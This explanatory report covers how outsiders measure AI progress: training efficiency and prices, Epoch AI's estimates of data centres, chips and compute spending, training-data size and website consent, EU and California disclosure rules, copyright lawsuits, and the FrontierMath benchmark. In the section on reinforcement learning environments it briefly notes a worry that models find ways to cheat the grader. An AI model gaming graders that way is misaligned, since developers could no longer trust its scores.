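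Estimates based on how soon a smaller model matches a leading model's overall capability can be far higher, at 16-fold a year or even above 40-fold, depending on how the analyst averages. Gaps in the compute record may inflate these estimates. For instance, OpenAI's o1 reached roughly the level of xAI's Grok 3 before Grok 3 came out, plausibly with less compute, but there is no good estimate of o1's compute. An analyst therefore has to start from Grok 3's 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which makes the later fall in the compute needed for that level look steeper than it was.

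Prices are another way to track progress, since they are public even when compute is not. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest model that could reach a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. The cost of reaching a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

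Prices fell most slowly for games, at 7- to 10-fold a year, and fastest for mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold. The price of a given level of performance fell at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. If that is right, part of the early fall came from shrinking profit margins rather than greater efficiency. Cheaper hardware explains little of the total fall, because the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has risen only about 1.5-fold a year since 2023.

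Other ways of measuring the price give quite different results. Epoch AI had earlier found that the price per token fell between 9- and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), by Zhu, tracks posted prices across the whole market, adjusted for model quality, and finds that they only halved each year over 2025 and 2026. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models used more and more tokens. The 13-fold figure measures how much less a buyer can pay for last year's performance, but many buyers moved on to models that use more tokens per task.

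### Compute as a sign of capability

As training becomes more efficient, the same amount of compute produces more capability each year. If efficiency improves 2.8-fold a year, a skill that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would take about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in 2026, which is well within reach of developers who were previously far from the frontier.

Training compute can be a poor guide to capability even among models from the same period. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI estimates that the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet used about an eighth as much training compute as GPT-4.5. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its compute, while the largest models' compute grew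 fivefold a year.

Progress in capabilities meanwhile sped up. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which has the highest compute estimate of any model, took the lead with 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). By November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken it with 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). None of the seven highest compute estimates is for an Anthropic model. Anthropic may have needed less compute than OpenAI to build a better model, or it may have used more than outsiders have been able to estimate.

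## Measuring data centres, chips and spending

A developer can keep the details of a training run private, but a large AI data centre is hard to hide. It needs permits, a grid connection and rows of cooling equipment that show up in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) presented a public database that uses such evidence, starting with 13 American sites. By December 2026, Epoch AI covered 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment can draw. Including cooling and other overheads, the sites could draw 19.6 GW, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW. Their average use is typically 60 to 80% of capacity.

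### Finding a site

Epoch AI first learns of most data centres through news reports, company announcements or social media posts, according to the *Methodology* for its data centre database. For example, it learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from the New York Times. Knowing only the county, its staff searched satellite images, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised buildings like ones Amazon had put up in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio, they also found sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. Epoch AI adds planned data centres to the database only after construction has started.

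From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse, but it can be identified by its combination of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators beside the building, and a nearby electrical substation. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show when land clearing begins and roofs go on. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

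Permits can provide details that the images don't show. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so the owner needs an air quality permit, and the paperwork lists how many generators there are and the capacity of each. It may also include blueprints and the number of buildings planned. Owners often install enough backup capacity to run the whole site at its peak, but at the largest AI data centres they increasingly install much less, so generator capacity alone can understate the site's peak power. Companies also volunteer some information. Crusoe, a data centre developer, gave the power capacity and number of chips for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, in a report on its environmental and social impact.

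### From fans to chips and dollars

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so a building's cooling capacity indicates how much power its computers can draw. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts the capacity of a cooling unit from its type, its floor space, and the number and size of its fans. Two formulas then convert cooling into power:

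IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, and 1.4 for everyone else. The cooling overhead, which is between 1 and the peak PUE, accounts for the heat from lighting and power supplies that the cooling system also has to remove.

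One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW), or about 30 MW per tower. A permit for the site gives the capacity as a flow of water, 144,480 gallons a minute. By industry convention, every 3 gallons a minute corresponds to 4,396 watts of cooling:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

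The two figures differ by less than 1%. Since Google's cooling overhead should be between 1 and 1.2, the building's IT power is between 175 and 210 MW. An overhead of 1.1 gives 191 MW. The next formula converts this into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking inside an AI server, and the IT overhead covers the other computing equipment in the building. For servers that don't use Nvidia chips, Epoch AI combines the two into a factor of 1.74. It usually has to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. Google mainly uses TPUs, chips of its own design. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose instead that the Omaha building held only Nvidia H100s, which Epoch AI lists at 700 watts each:

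191 MW ÷ (700 W × 1.74) ≈ 157,000 chips

Because different sites use different chips, Epoch AI converts computing capacity into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same combined peak speed:

H100e = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The last number is the H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The imaginary Omaha building has 157,000 H100e by definition, but it would have more with newer chips that do more work per watt.

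Epoch AI estimates cost more crudely, multiplying IT power by 38 billion dollars per GW, of which 26 billion is for servers and networks and 12 billion is for land, buildings and utilities. That puts the Omaha building at about 7.3 billion dollars. When the database launched, the rate was 44 billion dollars per GW of server power. Dividing by the IT overhead of 1.14 gives almost 39 billion per GW of IT power, so nearly all of the apparent fall in cost comes from the change of unit.

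### Errors and gaps

For some sites there are several kinds of evidence to compare. Epoch AI had six sources on the total power of each building at Stargate Abilene, with results from 139 to 190 MW. Some were direct reports of power capacity, and others came from the cooling equipment or the number of chips. If the number of chips is known, the calculation runs in the opposite direction:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

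Epoch AI trusts this method more than counting fans, but seldom has the chip count it requires. After comparing the six values, it chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent. It based this choice on its judgement of the sources rather than on an average, and the midpoint of the range is about 165 MW.

Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which gives a range of 136 to 267 MW for the Omaha building. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the cooling model's output was between 77% and 118% of that figure. But Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on the same figures, so it may be less accurate on a new site than this comparison suggests. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the cooling capacity could be off by a factor of two, depending on how the owner runs the equipment.

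Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, and its model gave an estimate of 1.5 GW for a single building. Epoch AI could tell this was wrong because it was unrealistic for a building of that size, but an overestimate of only 50% would be harder to notice. The model doesn't work at all on Amazon's standard design, which can house tens of thousands of chips without any obvious cooling fans outside.

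As of 3 December 2026, the database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% interval: 30 to 79%), up from about 15% at launch. The interval is wide partly because the world total is also an estimate. Many of the missing sites are probably smaller than 100 MW, since sites of that size attract less news coverage.

In the launch announcement, Epoch AI also forecast that five sites would pass 1 GW of total power by July 2026. According to its later figures, only three have: Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee and Stargate Abilene. The fourth-largest site has 636 MW of IT power, which would fall short of 1 GW even with overheads of 50%. The forecast for Colossus 2's computing capacity in 2026 was much closer, at 1.4 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, updated in late November 2026, puts it at 1.475 million.

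Even a perfect estimate of a site's capacity wouldn't show who uses it. SpaceX owns the chips at Colossus 2, but Epoch AI lists the site's users as SpaceX, Anthropic, Cursor and Reflection. Cloud companies often keep such arrangements secret, including how much of a site each customer rents. A data centre estimate therefore can't supply the missing figures for Anthropic's training compute.

### Testing what companies announce

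The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* uses similar images mainly to compare construction progress with what companies have announced, while Epoch AI tries to estimate megawatts and chip numbers from them. The two projects aren't fully independent, because the study's author had worked on Epoch AI's database.

In April 2025, Khazna, a data centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its site in Ajman were complete. An image from less than three weeks earlier shows that the builders hadn't finished laying the foundations. The steel frame was still only nearing completion in August, though Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company had promised that the site would be running by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the date for the first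 phase.

Aerial photographs can also show whether a company is keeping to its permits. In April 2025, a flight over xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis found 35 gas turbines, though the company had permission for only 15. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones.

The Federation of American Scientists is more cautious than Epoch AI about what satellite images reveal once a site is running, because little changes on the outside. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers who study compute, went further in late 2024, arguing that the number, type and power use of chips are all difficult to determine from such images. Epoch AI's method is consistent with their point about chip types, since it identifies those from sales and ownership data rather than images.

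### Counting chips from company accounts

Chip companies seldom publish how many AI chips they sell. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales starts from the revenue that the company reports each quarter. Nvidia's comments to investors help divide this among chip models, and press and analyst reports supply prices:

number of chips = revenue from a chip model ÷ average price

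Epoch AI attributes about 126 billion dollars of Nvidia's revenue up to October 2025 to the Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H100 and the similar H200. That would be 4.2 million chips at 30,000 dollars each, or 5 million at 25,000 dollars. Epoch AI's full model, which varies the price by year, gives 4.3 million. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company sold 4 million outside China. For the next generation, Blackwell, the model gives 2.54 million, about 15% below Huang's figure of 3 million. Both estimates are close to Huang's figures, although Epoch AI had partly adjusted its Hopper prices to fit his disclosure.

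Epoch AI uses different methods for other companies. Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's statements and divides it by an estimated price per chip. It bases that price on the cost of parts and Broadcom's profit margin. For Huawei, it combines analysts' estimates of chip volume. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* reports that most of the 90% intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Epoch AI is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon.

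Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined capacity of 2 million H100 equivalents, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. The number of chips rose by about 65% from the previous quarter, but their combined capacity doubled because Google was moving to more powerful TPUs.

H100e measures only peak arithmetic speed, but running a model also depends on memory and on communication between chips. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li used an index that includes both and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. A count in H100e can therefore understate growth in the amount of AI work the chips can do.

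Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating chip ownership starts from Nvidia's statements that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data centre revenue. It divides this among companies using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against the companies' capital spending. Analysts had put Meta's share at about 11%, but Epoch AI raised it to 13% for 2025 because an unchanged share would have meant that Nvidia chips made up a falling portion of Meta's capital spending during an AI boom. Its other estimates for 2025 are 21% for Microsoft, 9% each for Amazon and Google, and 7 to 8% for Oracle. The methodology does not explicitly model chips smuggled into China.

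These datasets depend on one another. Epoch AI uses data on chip ownership to infer which chips are in a data centre, data on data centres to estimate how many chips xAI owns, and data on chip sales to work out what share of the world's capacity the data centre database covers. An error in one dataset can therefore carry over into the others, and agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent datasets would be.

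Epoch AI publishes its code and corrections. Its *Changelog* records a bug in its Nvidia model, which used higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended and so counted too few chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis also models chip production and data centres, but sells the results to subscribers. It says it told clients in early September that Anthropic wanted at least a million TPUs, a month before Anthropic and Google confirmed the deal. That is impressive, but outsiders can't check how many of its other claims were wrong. Epoch AI also uses SemiAnalysis's price estimates in its own chip counts, so the two sources aren't fully independent.

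### Huawei's Horinger site

Epoch AI applied nearly all of these methods to a Huawei campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes three zones of almost identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the north zone because it has too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. The four remaining buildings have dense cooling equipment and a combined IT power capacity of 286 MW.

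Cottier and Bye also looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image seems to show water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, coloured "ghosts" around the fans suggest that they were turning when the satellite took the picture. These and similar signs indicate that three of the four buildings were operating by August 2026.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts those three buildings at only 170 MW, or 216 MW with the fourth. The latter is almost exactly 76% of 286 MW, and 76% is the reported share of server racks in use across the wider Horinger district. Cottier and Bye used Huawei's sales over time to estimate that the operating buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. A 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100. The total is 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

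The table compares Horinger with the three largest sites by computing capacity in Epoch AI's overview of the database. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Site | IT power | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |

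Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Colossus 2 has 5.6 times as much power and gets about 2.5 times as much computing per megawatt, so most of the gap comes from the size of the site and the rest from Horinger's less efficient Huawei chips. The uncertainty in Horinger's capacity alone means the share could be anywhere from 3 to 13%, and using the newer figure of 1.475 million H100e for Colossus 2 would lower the central estimate to 5.5%.

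The comparison covers only two sites, so it can't show how much compute China has in total. Cottier and Bye searched for other large Chinese data centres and found only two that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, but a country can also spread its chips over many smaller sites. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, when a building now under construction should open.

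### What developers spend on compute

Spending figures avoid the problem of unknown tenants because they track what each company pays for compute, wherever the chips are. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is an annual rate of close to 40 billion dollars, up from 433 million in 2023. Its spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

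OpenAI probably still spent more. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend 50 billion dollars on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Both developers' spending is growing faster than the supply of chips. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If spending is a fair guide to compute, the two companies are taking a rising share of the world's new capacity.

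In a filing with the US securities regulator on 2 November 2026, Anthropic reported that it had committed to more than 895 billion dollars of future spending, according to *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Most of this is for infrastructure, and about 448 billion dollars falls due before the end of 2030. That averages more than 100 billion dollars a year, over two and a half times the current rate of compute spending.

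Comparisons between Anthropic and OpenAI also depend on how each company does its accounting. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run some of the two developers' models on their own cloud services and share the revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic pays for the compute behind these services and books all the revenue as its own. Before 2026, OpenAI booked 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the compute. The same customer use could therefore raise Anthropic's compute bill but not OpenAI's.

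## What is known about training data

Outsiders can learn a good deal about a developer's compute from permits, satellite images and company accounts, but nothing about its training data. They want to know how much data there is, what it contains, where it came from, and on what terms the developer got it, for example under a licence from the owner. How many of these questions they can answer depends mostly on what the developer discloses.

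Developers of fully open models answer most questions about their training data. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a 16-billion-parameter model whose developers released the data mixtures and training code along with the weights. Even then, it is hard to establish the terms on which the data was obtained, because a list of web datasets doesn't show whether each website's owner agreed to its use. Developers of other downloadable models often publish a token count but not full details of the data. The leading closed developers publish neither, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all scored zero for properties of training data in the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

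### Inferring size and content

If a model's compute and parameter count are known, the counting rule works backwards: tokens ≈ compute ÷ (6 × parameters). For a closed model, the parameter count is usually missing too, so an estimator has to assume a ratio. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, used the standard one, about 20 training tokens per parameter, which gets the best performance out of a fixed amount of compute. Replacing parameters with tokens ÷ 20 gives:

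compute = 6 × tokens² ÷ 20, so tokens = √(20/6 × compute)

Villalobos and colleagues put GPT-4's training compute at around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and used this to estimate that it was trained on 13 trillion tokens. With Epoch AI's later figure of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same formula gives 8.4 trillion, but Epoch AI lists 4.9 trillion.

The formula can also be tried on models with published token counts. The compute figures below are from Epoch AI's table.

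| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens by the formula | Tokens reported | Reported ÷ formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 1.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 5.1 trillion | 15 trillion | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 trillion | 14.8 trillion | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.0 trillion | 36 trillion | 9 |

The ratio's estimate is too low every time. Developers often "overtrain" a smaller model, giving it more data than the ratio suggests, because smaller models are cheaper to run. The ratio also wasn't worked out for mixture-of-experts models, such as the last two in the table.

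Estimates of training data can be poor even when the parameter count is known. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day in August 2025, and Epoch AI lists 23 trillion training tokens for one and 150 trillion for the other. These are roughly what the counting rule gives for models with 4 and 5 billion active parameters, so Epoch AI probably calculated them from training compute. If OpenAI trained both models on much the same data, at least one figure is badly wrong.

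The content of training data is harder to infer than its size, but a model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, offers some clues. The most common kind builds its vocabulary from a sample of text by merging the most frequent pair of adjacent pieces and repeating this thousands of times. If the long runs of spaces typical of computer code merge very early, the sample probably contained a lot of code. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase et al., 2024) used the order of merges to recover the proportions of different kinds of text in the sample. Those proportions may not match the model's training data, because a developer may use a different mixture to build the tokenizer.

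Rights holders usually ask the narrower question of whether a model learned from their text. Tests for this, known as membership inference, commonly measure how confidently the model predicts the text. Developers commonly remove duplicates from training data, and many of these tests then do little better than chance. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) instead tests whether a whole dataset was used to build the tokenizer. It measures how strongly the dataset matches rare tokens in the vocabulary, and compares the result with that for tokenizers built without the dataset.

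### How much text there is

Villalobos and colleagues also estimated the total supply of public text written by humans. They started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. They took the average amount of plain text per page, 7,000 bytes, from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. A token takes up about 4 bytes.

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

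The paper's own central figure of 510 trillion comes from a simulation that varied each input over its range. The 95% interval is 130 to 2,100 trillion.

Two adjustments, for quality and repetition, convert this raw stock into an estimate of usable text. Much web text is too low in quality to help, and filtering experiments suggested that, after removing duplicates, a developer can keep 10 to 40% of it without much loss. But a developer can train on the same text several times. Repetition has diminishing returns, and Villalobos and colleagues assumed that it could make a dataset worth three to five times its size. Keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens and counting each one three times gives 306 trillion, close to their headline estimate of 300 trillion (90% interval: 100 to 1,000 trillion).

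The demand estimate is the average of two projections. One extends the historical growth of datasets, 2.4-fold a year, and the other calculates dataset size from projected compute using the square-root formula. Demand catches up with supply in 2028 in the median case, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. Overtraining brings the date forward, to 2027 if developers overtrain fivefold and to 2025 if they overtrain a hundredfold.

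The forecast depends on research findings as well as growth rates. In an earlier version, from 2022, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of high-quality text at only about 10 trillion tokens and expected it to run out by 2024. They assumed that good data was half web text and half curated material such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then showed that models trained on carefully filtered web text could outperform models trained on curated collections, and that repeating data during training did little harm.

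The stock seems to have lasted past the projected 2025 date. The largest token count any developer had reported by August 2025 was Qwen3's 36 trillion, about an eighth of the stock. For GPT-6 Astra, the formula gives 56 trillion tokens, or 125 trillion with fivefold overtraining. Compute spent on reinforcement learning would lower both numbers. In the median case, the stock runs out when a training run reaches 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 53 times Astra's compute. That would happen in early 2029 at fivefold growth a year, or well into the 2030s at the slower pace of the past year or so.

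Running out of human text would also matter less than it seemed to in 2024. Villalobos and colleagues already expected developers to find ways around the shortage, and considered synthetic data one of the most promising. Evidence at the time suggested that models trained repeatedly on the output of other models could become repetitive and unrealistic, but that synthetic data worked well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. OpenAI, Meta and xAI now say that they train on synthetic data, but not how much they use.

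Reinforcement learning environments are another input that the forecast leaves out. An environment is a setting in which a model can act, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, together with tasks and an automatic grader. For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers. Several put the price of a task at roughly 200 to 2,000 dollars, with rare ones at 20,000. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than a billion dollars on environments in a year. At the usual prices, a billion dollars would buy between half a million and five million tasks. Each task costs far more than a web page, and good ones are hard to make. Interviewees worried most about models finding ways to cheat the grader.

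Token counts are a poor measure of this kind of data, since a short task may keep a model working for hours. Sellers don't always know how customers use what they buy, and exclusive contracts cost roughly four to five times as much as shared ones. A growing part of what shapes a model comes from this private market, and there is no public count of the tasks sold.

### What website owners allow

The 300 trillion figure doesn't account for whether owners want their text used. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), a large audit by a group of volunteer researchers called the Data Provenance Initiative, studied this question for the websites behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three open collections of web text that many developers use. The first sample combined the 2,000 largest sites in each collection, 3,950 in all after removing overlaps. The second was a random 10,000 of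 the 10.1 million sites that appear in all three.

For each site, the researchers collected monthly copies of the terms of service and the robots.txt file from January 2016 to April 2024. Robots.txt lists the parts of a site that crawlers (programs that collect web pages) are asked not to visit. Crawlers can ignore it, and it has no legal force of its own.

Blocking of AI crawlers rose sharply in mid-2023, just after OpenAI and Google gave site owners a way to refuse AI training specifically. Within a year, the share of tokens from sites that completely blocked an AI crawler rose from about 1% to 5–7% across the three collections. The share rose from under 3% to 20–33% among the largest sites, and from 3% to nearly 45% among large news sites.

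These shares overstate what most developers lost, because a site counts as restricted if it blocks even one of the organisations studied. For the largest sites in C4, the combined figure is about 28%, compared with 25.9% for OpenAI's crawlers alone, 13.3% for Anthropic's, 9.8% for Google's AI crawler and 4.1% for Meta's. Blocking a crawler also doesn't remove text from existing copies. C4 comes from a crawl in April 2019, and anyone can still download it.

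Terms of service were stricter and often contradicted the same site's robots.txt. They restricted crawling for 45% of C4's tokens. If developers obeyed all these terms and C4 is typical of the web, the usable stock would fall from 300 to 165 trillion tokens. With datasets growing 2.4-fold a year, that would bring the exhaustion date forward by only about eight months. Consent probably has more effect on which text a model is trained on than on how much. Longpre and colleagues expected crawls that respect robots.txt to shift away from news and forums and towards company websites and online shops.

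### What disclosure laws yield

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers to publish a summary of the content used to train each new general-purpose model. For models already on the market before that date, developers have until August 2027. Developers fill in a six-page form, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls "a common minimal baseline". The form covers the size of the data, its sources, and how the developer dealt with opt-outs and illegal content. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since August 2026.

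OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the model's text data in the highest of the form's three size bands, "More than 10 trillion tokens". Images, audio and video are also in their highest bands. The latest data dates from 6 August 2026, four weeks before the model's release in the EU. OpenAI states that it used conversations from products such as ChatGPT, subject to users' settings, and synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

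The only dataset OpenAI names is Common Crawl. OpenAI doesn't say which version it used, although the archive changes every month. Where the form asks for the most relevant domain names, OpenAI lists categories such as "legal and government resources". Asked whether it had concluded commercial licences with rights holders, it ticked "Other" instead of yes or no, and described "broad partnerships" without naming a partner. It gives the crawling period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026 and names only its own crawler, GPTBot. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so the earliest material must have come from someone else, but OpenAI doesn't explain in the form how it got this material. A newspaper publisher could learn from the form how to block GPTBot in future, but not whether Astra was trained on its articles.

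xAI's summary for Grok 4.5 is similar. Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, compared it with ten other entries. xAI ticked the top band for every type of data and reported all six kinds of source on the form: public datasets, licensed data, other private data, its own crawling, user data and synthetic data. Meta and OpenAI gave the same six answers for their models. Smaller developers differed more. The Swiss AI Initiative reported only public datasets for its open model Apertus, and Bria, an image company, reported only licensed data.

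The size bands are too wide to be much use for comparing models. Grok 4.5 is in the same band as SmolLM3, an open model with three billion parameters, and the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Only one of the 11 entries, Bria's, has a precise figure. Maynard also points out that nobody has audited any of the answers.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a scoring system with 242 measures that separates transparency (whether the information is clear and complete) from usefulness (whether someone could act on it). An exhaustive search in January 2026 found only five public summaries of training content. Their article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, which they wrote for Tech Policy Press, reports that Apertus got straight A's and only Microsoft's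 Phi failed.

Enforcement seems to have prompted more developers to publish summaries. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 by 7 August 2026. By December, its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80, along with 46 models for which the lab could find no summary but thought one was needed. Small developers with open models got most of the top grades. GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Grok 4.5 got a C for both.

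The AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) grades OpenAI's summary of the training data for that earlier model. The section on synthetic data scores 93% for transparency, but the section on public datasets scores 8% for usefulness, mainly because Common Crawl was the only dataset OpenAI named. The lab grades only the summary and can't see the training data, so a developer could get an A for a summary that is clear and complete but false.

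California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires even less. Developers of generative AI for public use in the state must post "high-level" information about their training data. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law doesn't define that term and provides no compliance mechanism. The law also sets no specific penalty, according to Davis+Gilbert, another law firm. It isn't limited to the largest developers, and Goodwin (2026) advises companies that materially modify someone else's model to check whether the law covers them.

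OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all published statements about their training data under California's data transparency law. The first statements from OpenAI and Anthropic described the data broadly, without details of particular datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). xAI sued California over the law, but a federal judge refused to block enforcement, according to AI CERTs' *California's Data Transparency Law*.

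### What lawsuits have revealed

Lawsuits have produced more specific evidence, because a court can order a company to hand over internal records. According to the judge's June 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a California case brought by book authors, Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. It also bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, records showed that Meta had downloaded books from LibGen, a pirate library.

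This evidence covers only the companies that have been sued and the works in dispute, and it can show what a company downloaded without showing what a given model was trained on. Many claims are also still allegations. Reddit, for example, sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments to train Claude, and Anthropic's EU summaries don't say which sites it crawled. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that none of the summaries mentioned the data sources then at issue in lawsuits over AI training.

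### Why data has no record like the one for compute

Training data is harder for outsiders to track than compute. A training run needs chips that someone sold and electricity that someone supplied, so an outsider can check a developer's claim about compute against other evidence, whereas a dataset can be copied in private at almost no cost. Epoch AI has formulas for estimating a model's compute, parameters and power draw, but no formula can show which newspapers are in a dataset or whether their owners agreed. Compute also has a common unit, FLOP. The closest equivalent for data is a token count, which measures only size.

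Developers also have stronger reasons to keep data secret than compute, because a list of sources can help a rights holder sue, while a compute total may help a competitor only a little. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, the European think tank Open Future suggests that developers may also not want to admit that they all rely on essentially the same public text for pretraining. If they do, their data differs mostly in the licensed archives, user conversations, synthetic text and purchased tasks, which the EU form lets a developer describe in a sentence or two.

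## How individual benchmarks are built and where they fail

Outsiders can test a model without knowing its training data, but it is hard to make a test that stays informative as models improve. FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that Epoch AI launched in November 2024, illustrates most of the difficulties. At first, the best models solved less than 2% of it. By September 2026, models had solved every problem in its hardest tier, and Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of the problems.

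### How FrontierMath works

Epoch AI wanted FrontierMath to contain problems that no model could have seen, so it worked with more than 60 mathematicians to write new ones and kept nearly all of them private. The first 300 come in three tiers. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, describes Tier 1 as about as hard as difficult undergraduate or olympiad problems, Tier 2 as suited to advanced graduate students, and Tier 3 as similar to the exploratory problems of an early PhD. Tier 4 followed in mid-2025 with 50 problems, mostly by professors and postdocs. Each author did a few weeks of research in their own field and condensed the result into one question with a checkable answer.

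In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short Python function that returns its answer. A program then awards one point or none. Guessing almost never works, because the answers are typically large integers or complicated symbolic expressions.

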